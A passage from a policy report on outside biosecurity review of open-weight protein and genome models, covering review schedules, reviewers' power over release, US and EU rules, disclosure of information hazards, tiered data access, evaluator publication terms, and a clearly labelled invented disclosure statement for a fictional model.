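| 2 | Reviewers recommend exclusions, and the laboratory settles the data | 1.5 | 3 | Nothing, because the model is already trained |
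| 3–5 | The laboratory trains the model while reviewers agree on tests and thresholds | 3 | 4 | Nothing, because the laboratory has already chosen and run its tests |
| 6 | The laboratory runs the tests, and reviewers try the model through an interface | 3 | 5 | A short trial through an interface (1.5 expert-days) |
| 7 | The machine learning specialist tests an altered copy, and the team repeats doubtful tests | 3 | 5 | Nothing |
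| 8 | Reviewers write memos and meet the laboratory, which then decides | 3 | 2 | Short memos and one call (1.5 expert-days) |
| **Total** | | **15** | **22** | **6 expert-days** |

The shorter review has fewer expert-days because the reviewers have other jobs. The example assumes each can spare one day a week at short notice, so three reviewers supply six days in two weeks. At the $1,000 daily fee assumed earlier, the laboratory would save $9,000.

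The rushed version would save less time than it appears to. The training in weeks 3 to 5 has to happen anyway, and most groups would spend the two weeks before it preparing data. In that case, the full review delays the release by three weeks after training, only one week more than the rushed version. The 22 staff-days are about 5% of the 400 that ten people work in eight weeks, though one or two people would do most of the review work.

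With a two-week review, the laboratory can no longer correct the data cheaply. If the virologist finds a gap in the filter, fixing it would take 15 days of computing and cost more than the full review. The reviewers also see the test results before agreeing on which results would be worrying, which makes it easier for everyone to decide that the scores are acceptable. If a test fails, nobody has time to find out whether the model lacks the ability or the test was faulty.

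The most serious loss for an open-weight release is the week 7 work on an altered copy of the model. Without it, the reviewers can report that they found no problem in the documents or in a short trial of the model as built, but they can't say much about what people could do with the weights.

A laboratory that has only two weeks should narrow the question. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, but that extra documents don't help if evaluators have no time to read them. The laboratory could skip the interface, give the machine learning specialist the weights on the first day, and use most of the six expert-days to test whether an altered copy of the model outperforms public tools on the one or two abilities that most concern the virologist.

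Even the eight-week plan is tight. It allows ten working days for hands-on testing, half of what the European code considers appropriate for general-purpose models. It works only if the reviewers can adapt existing tests during weeks 3 to 5. If they have to build a new test, the laboratory should add at least a month. The plan leaves out the time to find reviewers, so the laboratory should start writing to them while it is still collecting data.

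## Whether reviewers can delay or stop a release

In the eight-week plan, the reviewers write memos and meet the laboratory, which then makes the release decision itself. The laboratory could promise the reviewers more influence. It should settle the terms before the review starts, because a developer will find it harder to accept a limit on its decision once it knows which result the limit would block.

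### From advice to a veto

Under an advice-only arrangement, the developer consults experts but decides for itself whether and when to release the model. This is the only arrangement with a clear public example among protein and genome models. Google DeepMind consulted experts about AlphaFold, and an internal council then reviewed the company's assessment. Advisers can speak freely because nobody holds them responsible for the outcome. But if the developer ignores an inconvenient objection, there may be no record of it.

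A simple safeguard is to require the developer to answer each reviewer objection in writing before release, explaining what it changed or why it changed nothing. Academics already do this for journal referees. The developer can still release the model over an objection, but a funder or a later reviewer can ask to see the written reasons.

Reviewers with a right to a fixed delay can hold the release once, for an agreed number of days. Without a time limit, the hold would in practice be a veto. For the genome model discussed earlier, 30 days would cover a 15-day retraining run and leave two weeks to repeat the tests. But a developer that has already decided to release the model can wait for the hold to end.

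Reviewers could also have the right to require a different form of release, such as hosted access instead of open weights. For most open-weight models this is the most useful power, because it prevents the irreversible step of releasing the weights and still lets the group publish its paper. If the group can't afford servers, though, requiring hosted access would prevent it from releasing the model.

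A veto stops the release in any form. Many reviewers would probably refuse this power, because they would have to answer for the lost research if they were wrong. If the pool of experts is small, one very cautious person could block many models. Even the US government's new system for reviewing risky pathogen experiments doesn't give outside experts a veto. The review body makes a recommendation and the funding agency decides, according to CITI Program, which runs training courses on research rules.

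None of the four stronger powers appears in the main safety statements for ESM3, Evo 2, ESMC and ESMFold2, or AlphaFold 3. A ten-person laboratory could reasonably promise written answers, plus one 30-day hold if two of its three reviewers ask for it. It could also agree before training on which test results would rule out releasing open weights. The laboratory could break these promises, but if it had published them in advance, others could tell.

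### No public case of a blocked release

There appears to be no public case of outside advice delaying, narrowing or stopping the release of a protein or genome model. The developers do not mention one in their main safety statements for the four releases compared earlier.

Evo 2 comes closest to a case of reviewers delaying or stopping a release, because Arc worked with some of the critics who wrote *AI and biosecurity*. Their criticism may well have affected how Arc tested the model, but the release was no narrower than Evo 1's.

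Two other developers restricted access, but neither attributes the decision to a reviewer. Google DeepMind described its block on some viral proteins as a trial of screening methods. EvolutionaryScale kept its larger ESM3 models on its own servers, which also protects a commercial product.

Developers may have shelved some models on reviewers' advice without saying so publicly. A developer that shelves a model has nothing to announce, and explaining why could draw attention to what the model can do. The lack of public cases therefore doesn't prove that reviewers have no influence, but it gives outsiders no reason to assume that they do.

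### Who makes the decision

In a university group, the principal investigator, who leads the laboratory and holds the grant, usually decides whether to release a model. The university may own the software and could intervene. Students and collaborators elsewhere may also have copies of the weights, and any of them could publish, so a promise to reviewers to delay or stop a release has to bind everyone with a copy.

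The investigator is under pressure to release early and openly. A rival group may publish first, and a student may need the paper to graduate. Journals and funders may expect open code and data. An exception is easier to negotiate when applying for the grant than after a journal has accepted the paper. EBRC argues that managed access would cost too much for the academic groups that build many of these models, so even an investigator who agrees with a reviewer may have no affordable alternative to open weights.

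At a non-profit institute such as Arc or Biohub, the leadership normally decides whether to release a model, under a board's oversight. Such an institute has no investors expecting a return, but donors and staff may see free release as its purpose. A large institute is more likely than a university group to be able to pay for hosting, and Biohub already runs a platform that restricts what users can ask for.

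A start-up's chief executive answers to a board, which often includes investors. Those investors may want open weights, to attract users, or closed weights, to protect the product. Advice to withhold a model is easier to accept when it matches the business plan. Delay is a more serious problem, especially for a company that needs a successful launch to raise its next funding round. Reviewers who want the power to delay a release should ask for a contract that the board has approved, since the board could overrule a promise from the chief executive alone.

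### Committees, funders, journals and hosting sites

Several existing bodies can hold up parts of a biology project. None of them routinely controls the publication of weights.

| Body | What it can hold back | Could it stop a release of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional biosafety committee | Laboratory experiments, including tests of a model's designs | Not under current or proposed federal rules |
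| Institutional dual-use committee | Proposals for potentially dangerous experiments | Not for purely computational work |
| Funder | Its money | Only if the grant terms make release conditional on review |
| Journal | The paper | Only if the developer waits for acceptance before publishing the weights |
| Model-hosting site | The copy on its own site | No, because the developer can publish elsewhere |

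Biosafety committees are the most familiar of these to biologists. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires the institutions it supports to have one if they work with recombinant or synthetic DNA. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed to strengthen the committees' role and extend its rules to all biohazards, with public comment open until 19 October 2026. According to NIH's summary of the draft (2026), it covers only laboratory research involving disease-causing agents, genetically modified cells or organisms, toxins or prions, so it would not cover model weights. A committee could stop a group from making its model's designs in the laboratory, but not from publishing the model.

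Funders could do more than they do now by requiring an outside review before release, paying for it, and holding back the last instalment of the grant until the group has answered the reviewers in writing. But this would not affect companies that rely on private investment.

A journal has no influence over weights that are already public, as Evo 2's were when *Nature* published the paper. It could ask authors to keep the weights private until its referees had finished their reviews, but researchers who want to publish first would have a reason to submit to another journal.

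Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could refuse a model or take it down. There appears to be no public example of a site doing this to a protein or genome model for biosecurity reasons. Taking a model down would slow its spread only if the site acted before many people had downloaded it.

### US dual-use policy and computational models

On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced a 2024 policy as the main US rules on dual-use research, which is research that people could use for both good and harm. The new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could seriously damage society. Experiments that might have such results need an independent review before they can receive federal money.

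Computational work is largely outside the ban. Developing models and software, or using them to design new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Entities of concern are foreign institutions and individuals that the government will list, and the term also covers work in listed countries. Review is required once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came from computational research, so training a genome model and publishing its weights does not trigger it.

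A team seeking a federal grant to train a genome model would probably still have to state in writing that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy counts genomics, proteomics and bioinformatics as life sciences research, and institutions with federal life sciences funding must check all such research against the banned categories. The team could normally make this statement with confidence, because the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research requires work with a biological agent. The government's review body may audit up to a quarter of these statements each year, but it would check the grant proposal, not the finished model.

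Specialists had pointed out this gap before the government wrote the new policy. The National Academies, which held a workshop on publishing computational biology in April 2025, noted that dual-use policies typically focused on physical laboratory work and gave little help with judging computational studies. That September, EBRC recommended narrowly defining the computational pathogen research that would require review, both before a grant and before a model's deployment. The government chose monitoring instead. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology. The policy gives that group no power over releases.

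The system was still incomplete in late 2026. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their own committees. Neither the policy nor CITI Program's explanation of it records whether agencies met the first two deadlines. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments continues until the guidance and the review body are in place.

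The new institutional committees could still be useful to a university group, which could voluntarily ask its committee to review a model. Each committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the work they review, and it must protect sensitive information. The members will mostly know about pathogen experiments, so the group would still need someone who understands what a genome model's scores mean.

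The policy also shows how a compulsory review might work. The national body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 days in urgent cases, and must report publicly each year. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be ineligible for future funding for up to five years. The policy only encourages research institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, although not following them may affect later applications. An interagency group will consider whether to extend controls to privately funded experiments.

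Journals receive only suggestions. Editors "could consider" scrutinizing papers on potentially dangerous experiments more closely, and authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks. A paper about a purely computational model would not count as one of these papers.

### The argument for compulsory review

Bloomfield's group argued in *AI and biosecurity* that voluntary assessment would not be enough. It noted that model developers were under pressure to publish quickly, often lacked biosecurity expertise, and had no standard way to assess risk. The group compared model development with research on human subjects and on live Ebola virus, where society does not rely on scientists' promises alone. It called the 2024 community commitments a crucial first step, and two of its members had signed them as supporters.

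The group wanted a US federal agency to have the power to require independent evaluation of certain models before release and to impose safety measures if necessary. Officials would set thresholds in advance and favour openness by default. The rules would cover companies and universities, whoever paid for the work. Open weights would need special attention because other scientists had modified Evo 1's published weights within weeks of its release, although that case involved a harmless family of viruses.

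Epoch AI's later count of documented risk assessments fits the group's prediction, although most of the models without an assessment probably did not need one. Raj Panjabi made a similar case in October 2026 in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calling for clear triggers for action before a crisis, in addition to voluntary safeguards.

Some critics think compulsory review is premature. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying that making biological weapons is very complicated and that researchers should understand what these models can do before governments regulate them. Anita Cicero, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that governments should listen to developers about the next generation of models, and that automated laboratories might reduce the expertise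 an attacker needs.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a government should have the power to restrict a model before anyone has shown in a laboratory that it is dangerous. They are closer on testing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants better evidence about capabilities, and compulsory testing would produce some. Bloomfield's group expected that the models of 2024 would not show substantial risk in such tests. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a middle course. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the most advanced biological tools, including non-commercial ones, though testing alone would not give it the power to stop a release.

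Another objection is that compulsory review would burden harmless science. EBRC reports that developers tend to see strict controls as excessive for small, poorly defined risks. The shortage of experts adds to the burden. At the earlier example's rate of 20 full reviews a year, a law that covered 180 models a year would require nine years of reviews for each year's models. Even rules confined to laboratory research draw this complaint. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the microbiologists' society ASM warned that the July 2026 policy defines its categories so broadly that it will hinder the response to future outbreaks.

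Bloomfield's group tried to avoid this by proposing a very narrow rule. It would initially cover models trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations on very large amounts of biological data, or with less computing on especially sensitive data that are not widely available. The larger Evo 2 model used about a 44th of that number of operations, and its training data were public and left out viruses that infect humans. ESM3 also used far less computing than the threshold. The proposal would probably have exempted both models and nearly every university model.

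That answers most of the objection about burden, but it also limits the protection the rule would provide, which would depend heavily on officials' judgement of which data are sensitive. A small group training a modest model on new measurements of how viruses spread should expect scrutiny, while a group using public genomes could usually ignore the law. With so few reviewers, this division is sensible as long as officials can revise it when models improve.

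Many protein designers would put the controls on DNA synthesis rather than on model release. At the January 2025 workshop that followed the community commitments, several argued that a design is not a hazard until somebody makes it, so the best place to intervene is the company that makes the DNA. Bloomfield's group supports compulsory screening of DNA orders but does not think it would catch everything. EBRC also wants several layers of protection, because better models may need fewer laboratory trials to find a design that works. In the United States, screening was incomplete in mid-2026, and Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter that June asking lawmakers to make it mandatory.

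Strict national rules might also push developers to release their models from another country. To see how concentrated the field was, Bloomfield's group checked where authors were based for 59 publications on biological models. Of these publications, 58% had at least one author in the United States, and 83% had at least one in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. Of the 20 models trained with the most computing power, 18 had a US author.

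These figures suggest that a US rule could have covered most of the largest models in 2024, but not that it would have delayed or stopped their release. A paper with one American author may come mainly from a laboratory abroad, and a colleague there could publish the weights. For this reason, Bloomfield's group wanted countries to harmonise their standards, but thought those with the most advanced AI should put effective evaluation ahead of uniformity. Few academics would move country to avoid a 30-day review, but an international team might well have a member abroad upload the files instead.

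### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks. Qureshi and colleagues examined whether this duty could apply to ESM3. The model would first have to count as general-purpose, and the Act's wording leaves some room for that. One of its explanatory recitals treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, as showing significant generality, and even ESM3-open is larger than that.

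The European Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is excluded. ESM3 does not meet their language criterion, and they list models of weather or physical systems as examples of excluded models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so ESM3 is probably excluded, though this is not certain.

A general-purpose model must then meet the test for systemic risk. The Act automatically applies this label to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about ten times what the largest ESM3 used. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities, and the criteria list biological sequences as a type of input and output. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the quickest remedy and would prefer to combine it with a revision of the guidelines. Lawmakers could also amend the Act so that models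 that aren't general-purpose can count as systemic risks, or add biological models to the EU's export controls.

Designation would not by itself give outside reviewers a veto. The provider would have to assess and mitigate the risks, typically by restricting access. A small laboratory's genome model would be even less likely than ESM3 to fall under these rules. If it used only as much computing as Evo 1, it would meet neither the guidelines' computing criterion nor their language criterion.

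California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws concern the most powerful AI models, and a university protein model is not one of them.

Federal proposals have a similar focus. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced on 23 July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's co-sponsor Scott Franklin describes the target as "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. On that description, a university group or a small protein-design start-up would be exempt. The duties might apply to the protein models of a company like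 Google DeepMind, depending on how the final text defines an advanced model.

None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but it was not law in early December. Another bipartisan group in the House had released only an outline of its legislation, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

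*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that rules written for large language models might work less well for biological tools, which need less computing power and are often open source. The laws and bills of 2026 mostly still have this limitation. A small US developer of a purely computational model must obey its grant terms and export controls, but no federal dual-use rule requires it to consult an outside biosecurity reviewer before publishing the weights.

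## Reporting findings without creating an information hazard

A small developer that voluntarily consults reviewers also decides how much to publish about the review. Readers can judge the review only if they know what the reviewers examined and how they reached their conclusion. But a precise account of what a model does well in a dangerous area could show someone which model to download and what to try with it. It could also draw attention to a possibility that few people had considered.

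In software, a researcher who finds a security flaw usually tells the company privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes. This also works for a hosted biological AI model, but not for an open-weight one, which the developer can't fix after release. If reviewers find a weakness in an open-weight model before release, the developer can correct it and then describe it fairly safely, but if they find it afterwards, they may have to keep it confidential for years.

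Allowing developers to withhold dangerous results also lets them hide embarrassing ones by giving the same excuse. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A developer can follow the 2024 community commitments' warning against creating roadmaps for misuse and still publish most of what readers need.

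### Sorting the contents of a review

| Handling | Contents | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly always | Who the reviewers were, when they worked, what access they had, what the developer asked, what they concluded, and any dissent | These facts describe the review, so they give an attacker almost nothing |
| Publish with care | Test design, scores, and comparisons with public tools | Readers need them to check the conclusion, but fine detail can show where a model is most useful for harm |
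| Restrict | Harmful outputs, the exact inputs and settings behind them, and specific gaps in safeguards | An attacker could use them directly, and most readers can judge the review without them |

Even the items that are safest to publish have exceptions. A reviewer who works in a government laboratory may not be free to give their name. The developer can then publish that person's field and type of employer, and name the other reviewers. The developer can phrase its questions in the general terms of published capability lists, such as whether the model helps to design viruses that evade immunity. A dissenting reviewer can state a recommendation, such as withholding the weights, without giving all the evidence for it.

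Reporting scores takes more judgement. EvolutionaryScale published ESM3-open's average score on viral proteins, with and without data exclusion. These averages show how much the exclusion changed performance without revealing which viruses the model handled best, as a ranking of individual viruses would. Readers also need to know what kind of user a test was meant to represent. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), distinguishes tests that imitate typical users from those that imitate specialists or malicious users. A low score on a test that imitates typical users is poor evidence of what a trained virologist could do with the model.

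A developer should decide how much detail to publish before it sees the results. If it publishes full scores for harmless models and only a summary for a worrying one, readers can infer from the change that something is wrong.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an information hazard. SecureBio withholds material that falls within its BioTIER refusal set, a list of requests it thinks a chatbot should refuse. It also withholds material it judges hazardous after consulting people in universities, civil society and government. Developers can't use a list of chatbot requests to decide whether a genome model's test scores are safe to publish. A small group could ask its security or screening specialist to read everything it plans to publish, including the supplement and the code repository, because test scripts and raw outputs can reveal what the authors left out of the paper.

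If the specialist and the laboratory disagree about whether to publish a detail, the laboratory should hold it back until another expert has looked at it, because a published detail can't be withdrawn. The laboratory should also set a date for reconsidering, or the detail may stay secret because nobody remembers to ask.

A useful example can often be published if its hazardous details are carefully edited out. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio quoted one of the model's replies but replaced the harmful goal and the correct tools with bracketed descriptions, so readers could see how the model had behaved without learning the answer.

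### Where developers publish findings now

The Biosecurity Statements Repository, the 2025 collection that quotes Google DeepMind on AlphaFold 3, shows how much developers' statements vary. Its compilers gathered between 10 and 20 examples, sorted them by what each developer had done, and kept the exact wording. The most minimal statements only acknowledge that people could misuse the tool, and may be a single line in a model card. Others describe expert engagement, changes to training data, evaluations, or consultation with the wider community.

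The repository lists running an evaluation and publishing its tests or results as separate actions. Its summary of AlphaFold 3 lists an evaluation by the developers but not publication of the results. The repository has so few examples, all chosen because a statement existed, that it can't show how common any practice is.

The compilers also hope that new developers will borrow language from the collection. That would help a group that has never written about misuse, but borrowed sentences can easily make a review sound more thorough than it was. It is safer to borrow only the headings and write new answers.

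Where developers publish their findings affects who reads them. A passage in the paper, as with Evo 2, is permanent and easy to cite but has little room for detail. A supplement like ESM3's has room for tests and scores, and a separate document like Google DeepMind's has room for the reasoning.

Users are more likely to see a model card than a paper's appendix because the card is next to the download button. On ESMFold2's Hugging Face page, Biohub gives safety only a few sentences and leaves the details to the paper's appendix. The page showed 273,996 downloads in a month, though that overstates the number of readers because it includes automated downloads and repeat users. A few more sentences on the card would still probably reach more people than several pages in the appendix.

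Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections if it finds a mistake or changes its opinion. When readers have only a developer's summary of a review, they have to trust that the developer described the advice fairly.

A small group could split its report, putting a one-page statement in the model card, the tests in the paper's supplement, and the reviewers' signed memo beside both.

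### Adapting the STREAM checklist

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff from METR and SecureBio, consulted 23 experts and wrote it mainly for reports on general-purpose models. It has 28 questions, some of them alternatives, in six groups, and comes with a three-page template. The standard covers the quality of the report, not the test, so a developer could answer every question about a poorly chosen test.

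Most of the questions suit protein and genome models with some changes.

| What STREAM asks for | Fit | Change for a protein or genome model |
|---|---|---|
| The threat behind the test, and the results that would confirm or rule out concern | Good | Take the capability from a published list and set the threshold before training |
| An example question and answer | Poor for dangerous tasks | Show a harmless stand-in, such as a protein from a food bacterium |
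| The number of test items and the scoring method | Good | Give the number of laboratory datasets or generated sequences, and the measure |
| Who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | Partial | Report this if experts judged the outputs; skip it if the score is a comparison with laboratory measurements |
| The exact version tested | Good | Identify the file that the developer will publish |
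| Safeguards in place, and efforts to draw out the model's ability | Partial | Describe data exclusion, generation settings and further training instead of refusals and prompts |
| Typical scores, uncertainty and number of runs | Good | Group the results so that no single pathogen stands out |
| Results under other test conditions | Good | Compare trial models trained with and without the excluded data |
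| A comparison with human performance | Poor | Compare with the best public tool and explain the choice |
| The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, expected progress, time spent on interpretation, and disagreements | Good | Answer as written |

A group with little money should start with the last row, on what would disprove its conclusion, because it requires no extra tests. A laboratory might write that it would no longer consider its model low-risk if an altered copy outperformed every public tool on a named capability. Another group could then check, and the laboratory would have trouble explaining away the result.

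McCaslin and colleagues also warn about developers who report only tests run with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is. The equivalent for an open genome model is to report tests of the original weights but not of an altered copy.

When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving it out, showing it to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the report. If a small laboratory has no access to such an institute, its outside reviewers can provide the statement, since they have already seen the results. They could confirm that they read the omitted material and say whether it affects the conclusion.

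### Tiered disclosure through IBBIS

A third party's statement still doesn't let other scientists check the work, but tiered disclosure lets some of them do so. Authors publish a paper openly and deposit the sensitive material with an organisation that decides who else may see it.

The best example is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The team examined how well the software that DNA companies use to screen orders recognises AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They found a weakness and worked with makers of the software to reduce it before publishing. The public paper covers the general method, the overall results and the improvement.

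IBBIS, the initiative that works on DNA synthesis screening, holds the data and code that the team considered too sensitive to publish. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the authors, explained the access rules in a company post when the paper appeared:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS and gives their identity, employer and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate researcher doing relevant work.
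3. IBBIS holds the material in several tiers according to hazard, from low-risk summaries through technical data to the most sensitive software.
4. An approved applicant signs an agreement, which includes a duty of confidentiality, before receiving anything.

The terms allow IBBIS to lower the restrictions when the material becomes less dangerous. They also provide for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to cover the long-term cost. According to Horvitz, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard.

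The arrangement is better than asking readers to take everything on trust, because a qualified sceptic can apply for the data and repeat the analysis. It still depends on the judgement of the committee, which could favour well-known institutions. A signed agreement also can't prevent a determined person from leaking a file. IBBIS was not fully independent of the study, since Tessa Alexanian, the second author, worked there. Another group could avoid that overlap by choosing a custodian whose staff did not co-author the paper.

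Tiered disclosure is much less useful for tests of an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights can run similar tests, so restricting access to the scores only adds some time and effort for an attacker. Tiered disclosure makes more sense for things that are hard to recreate, such as a copy of the model that reviewers have altered or a test that took experts months to write. If a result is too dangerous to publish and anyone could rediscover it from the weights, the developer has a strong reason not to publish the weights.

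A small laboratory shouldn't assume that IBBIS will store its files. It would have to ask, and probably couldn't offer an endowment. The laboratory's own university may be a more realistic custodian, because many universities already control access to sensitive data such as human genomes. The university would need at least one biosecurity specialist to help judge applications for access, and a named office to answer them after the original team has moved on.

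### Who controls what an evaluator publishes

Large AI companies announced new terms in late 2026 for outside evaluators of general-purpose models. The evaluators mostly study risks other than biology, but the terms address a problem that a university group also has, which is that reviewers who see confidential material need some freedom to report on it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic argued that it can't make all its safety information public, because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It can't veto publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом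 на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes Anthropic's terms and gives examples of these categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

The right to comment on redactions mattered within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, a much broader right than the October announcement described. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

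METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much of the argument is missing, although they can't check that part. On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low but, despite the redactions, was able to disagree publicly by saying it thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

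OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce and Apollo Research have described their own terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

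| Evaluator and developer | What the developer can have removed | What the evaluator may say about it | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | What it thinks of the redactions, and whether they were justified | No veto for Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
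| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Facts learned from staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| SecureBio's general rules | Confidential business information, but not poor results | Whether redactions materially affect its conclusions | SecureBio itself withholds information hazards |

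In all four arrangements, the evaluator can at least tell readers when missing material matters. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this openness about a review's conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will also report which access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some authority over the company will see the findings that the public can't.

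OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to ban publishing results about internal-only models, but if small developers copied the rule, nobody would hear about the cases in which advice persuaded a developer to keep a model private. A laboratory could instead let its reviewers report, perhaps a year later, that it had shelved a model on their advice, without describing what the model could do.

### Terms a small developer could copy

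A university group needs fewer reasons to remove anything than OpenAI or Anthropic does. It could agree to these terms before the review starts:

- Each reviewer may publish a signed statement, and the laboratory can't block it.
- The laboratory sees the statement ten working days in advance. It may ask for the removal of personal data, a partner's unpublished data, and information hazards.
- The reviewers decide whether something is an information hazard. The laboratory can't use that label to remove an unfavourable conclusion.
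- The reviewers may say what kind of material is missing and whether it affects their conclusion.
- Any delay to the statement ends when the laboratory publishes the weights.

Unless the terms require the laboratory to publish the criticism by the time it releases the model, the laboratory could publish it a month later, when it would be too late to act on. A reviewer who learns an important fact in conversation should also ask for it in writing, to avoid a later argument about what the laboratory said.

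These terms add almost no work or expense, but they require reviewers to sign a judgement that may turn out to be wrong. Some specialists will agree to advise but refuse to sign. The laboratory should then describe their work as a consultation and not imply that they approved the release.

### A disclosure statement for an invented model

The statement below is for an imaginary model called BrineDNA, which a university laboratory trained on bacteria used to ferment food. The people, dates and results are also invented. The laboratory judged the model to be at level 2 of the NTI framework, so it commissioned a short written review instead of the eight-week version.

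| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model and release | BrineDNA 1.0, a genome model with 200 million parameters. We published the weights, code and list of training data on 10 August 2026. |
| Training data | 4,100 public genomes of bacteria from fermented food. We included no viruses that infect animals or plants. Some bacterial genomes contain the DNA of bacteriophages, which we did not remove. |
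| Reviewers | Dr A. Sample, microbiologist, and Dr B. Sample, DNA-screening specialist. Neither works at our university or has shared a paper or grant with us in the past five years. We paid each $2,000, whatever they concluded. |
| Dates and time | Each reviewer spent one day on the data list in May, before training, and one day on the finished model in July. |
| Access | Data list, draft paper, all test results, and use of the final model through an interface for five days. They did not have the weights. |
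| Questions | Should we remove any data? Does the model add to what public tools can do to make a microbe more harmful? Is an open-weight release reasonable? |
| Tests | On 28 public sets of measurements for viral proteins, the average correlation was 0.02 over five runs (range 0.00 to 0.05). The best public tool we tried scored 0.38. The supplement describes the method. |
| Not tested | Further training on other data, use with an AI agent, and laboratory performance of the model's designs. |
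| Reviewers' conclusion | "We found no added ability of concern in the model as supplied. We can't judge altered copies." |
| Disagreement | Dr B. Sample advised us to remove genomes with antibiotic-resistance genes that can spread between bacteria. We kept them because food-safety laboratories need to recognise these genes. |
| Changes made | We removed 46 genomes that Dr A. Sample identified as coming from hospital patients. |
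| Power over release | The reviewers could not delay or stop it. We promised to answer their advice in writing before publication, and the answers are in the supplement. |
| Withheld | Scores for individual resistance genes. Both reviewers saw them and agree that they do not change the conclusion. |
| What would change our view | An altered copy that outperforms public tools at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. |
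| Corrections | We will date any change to this page. Readers can write to the laboratory's biosecurity contact, and the reviewers may publish their own comments. |

The statement discloses some weaknesses. Nobody tested an altered copy of the model, even though users can download the weights, and one reviewer disagreed with the laboratory about the data. Two days of work from each reviewer is probably enough for a narrow model of food bacteria, though a reader may decide it was too little. The same statement would be inadequate for a general genome model that had produced working viruses.

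### Signs that a statement says too little

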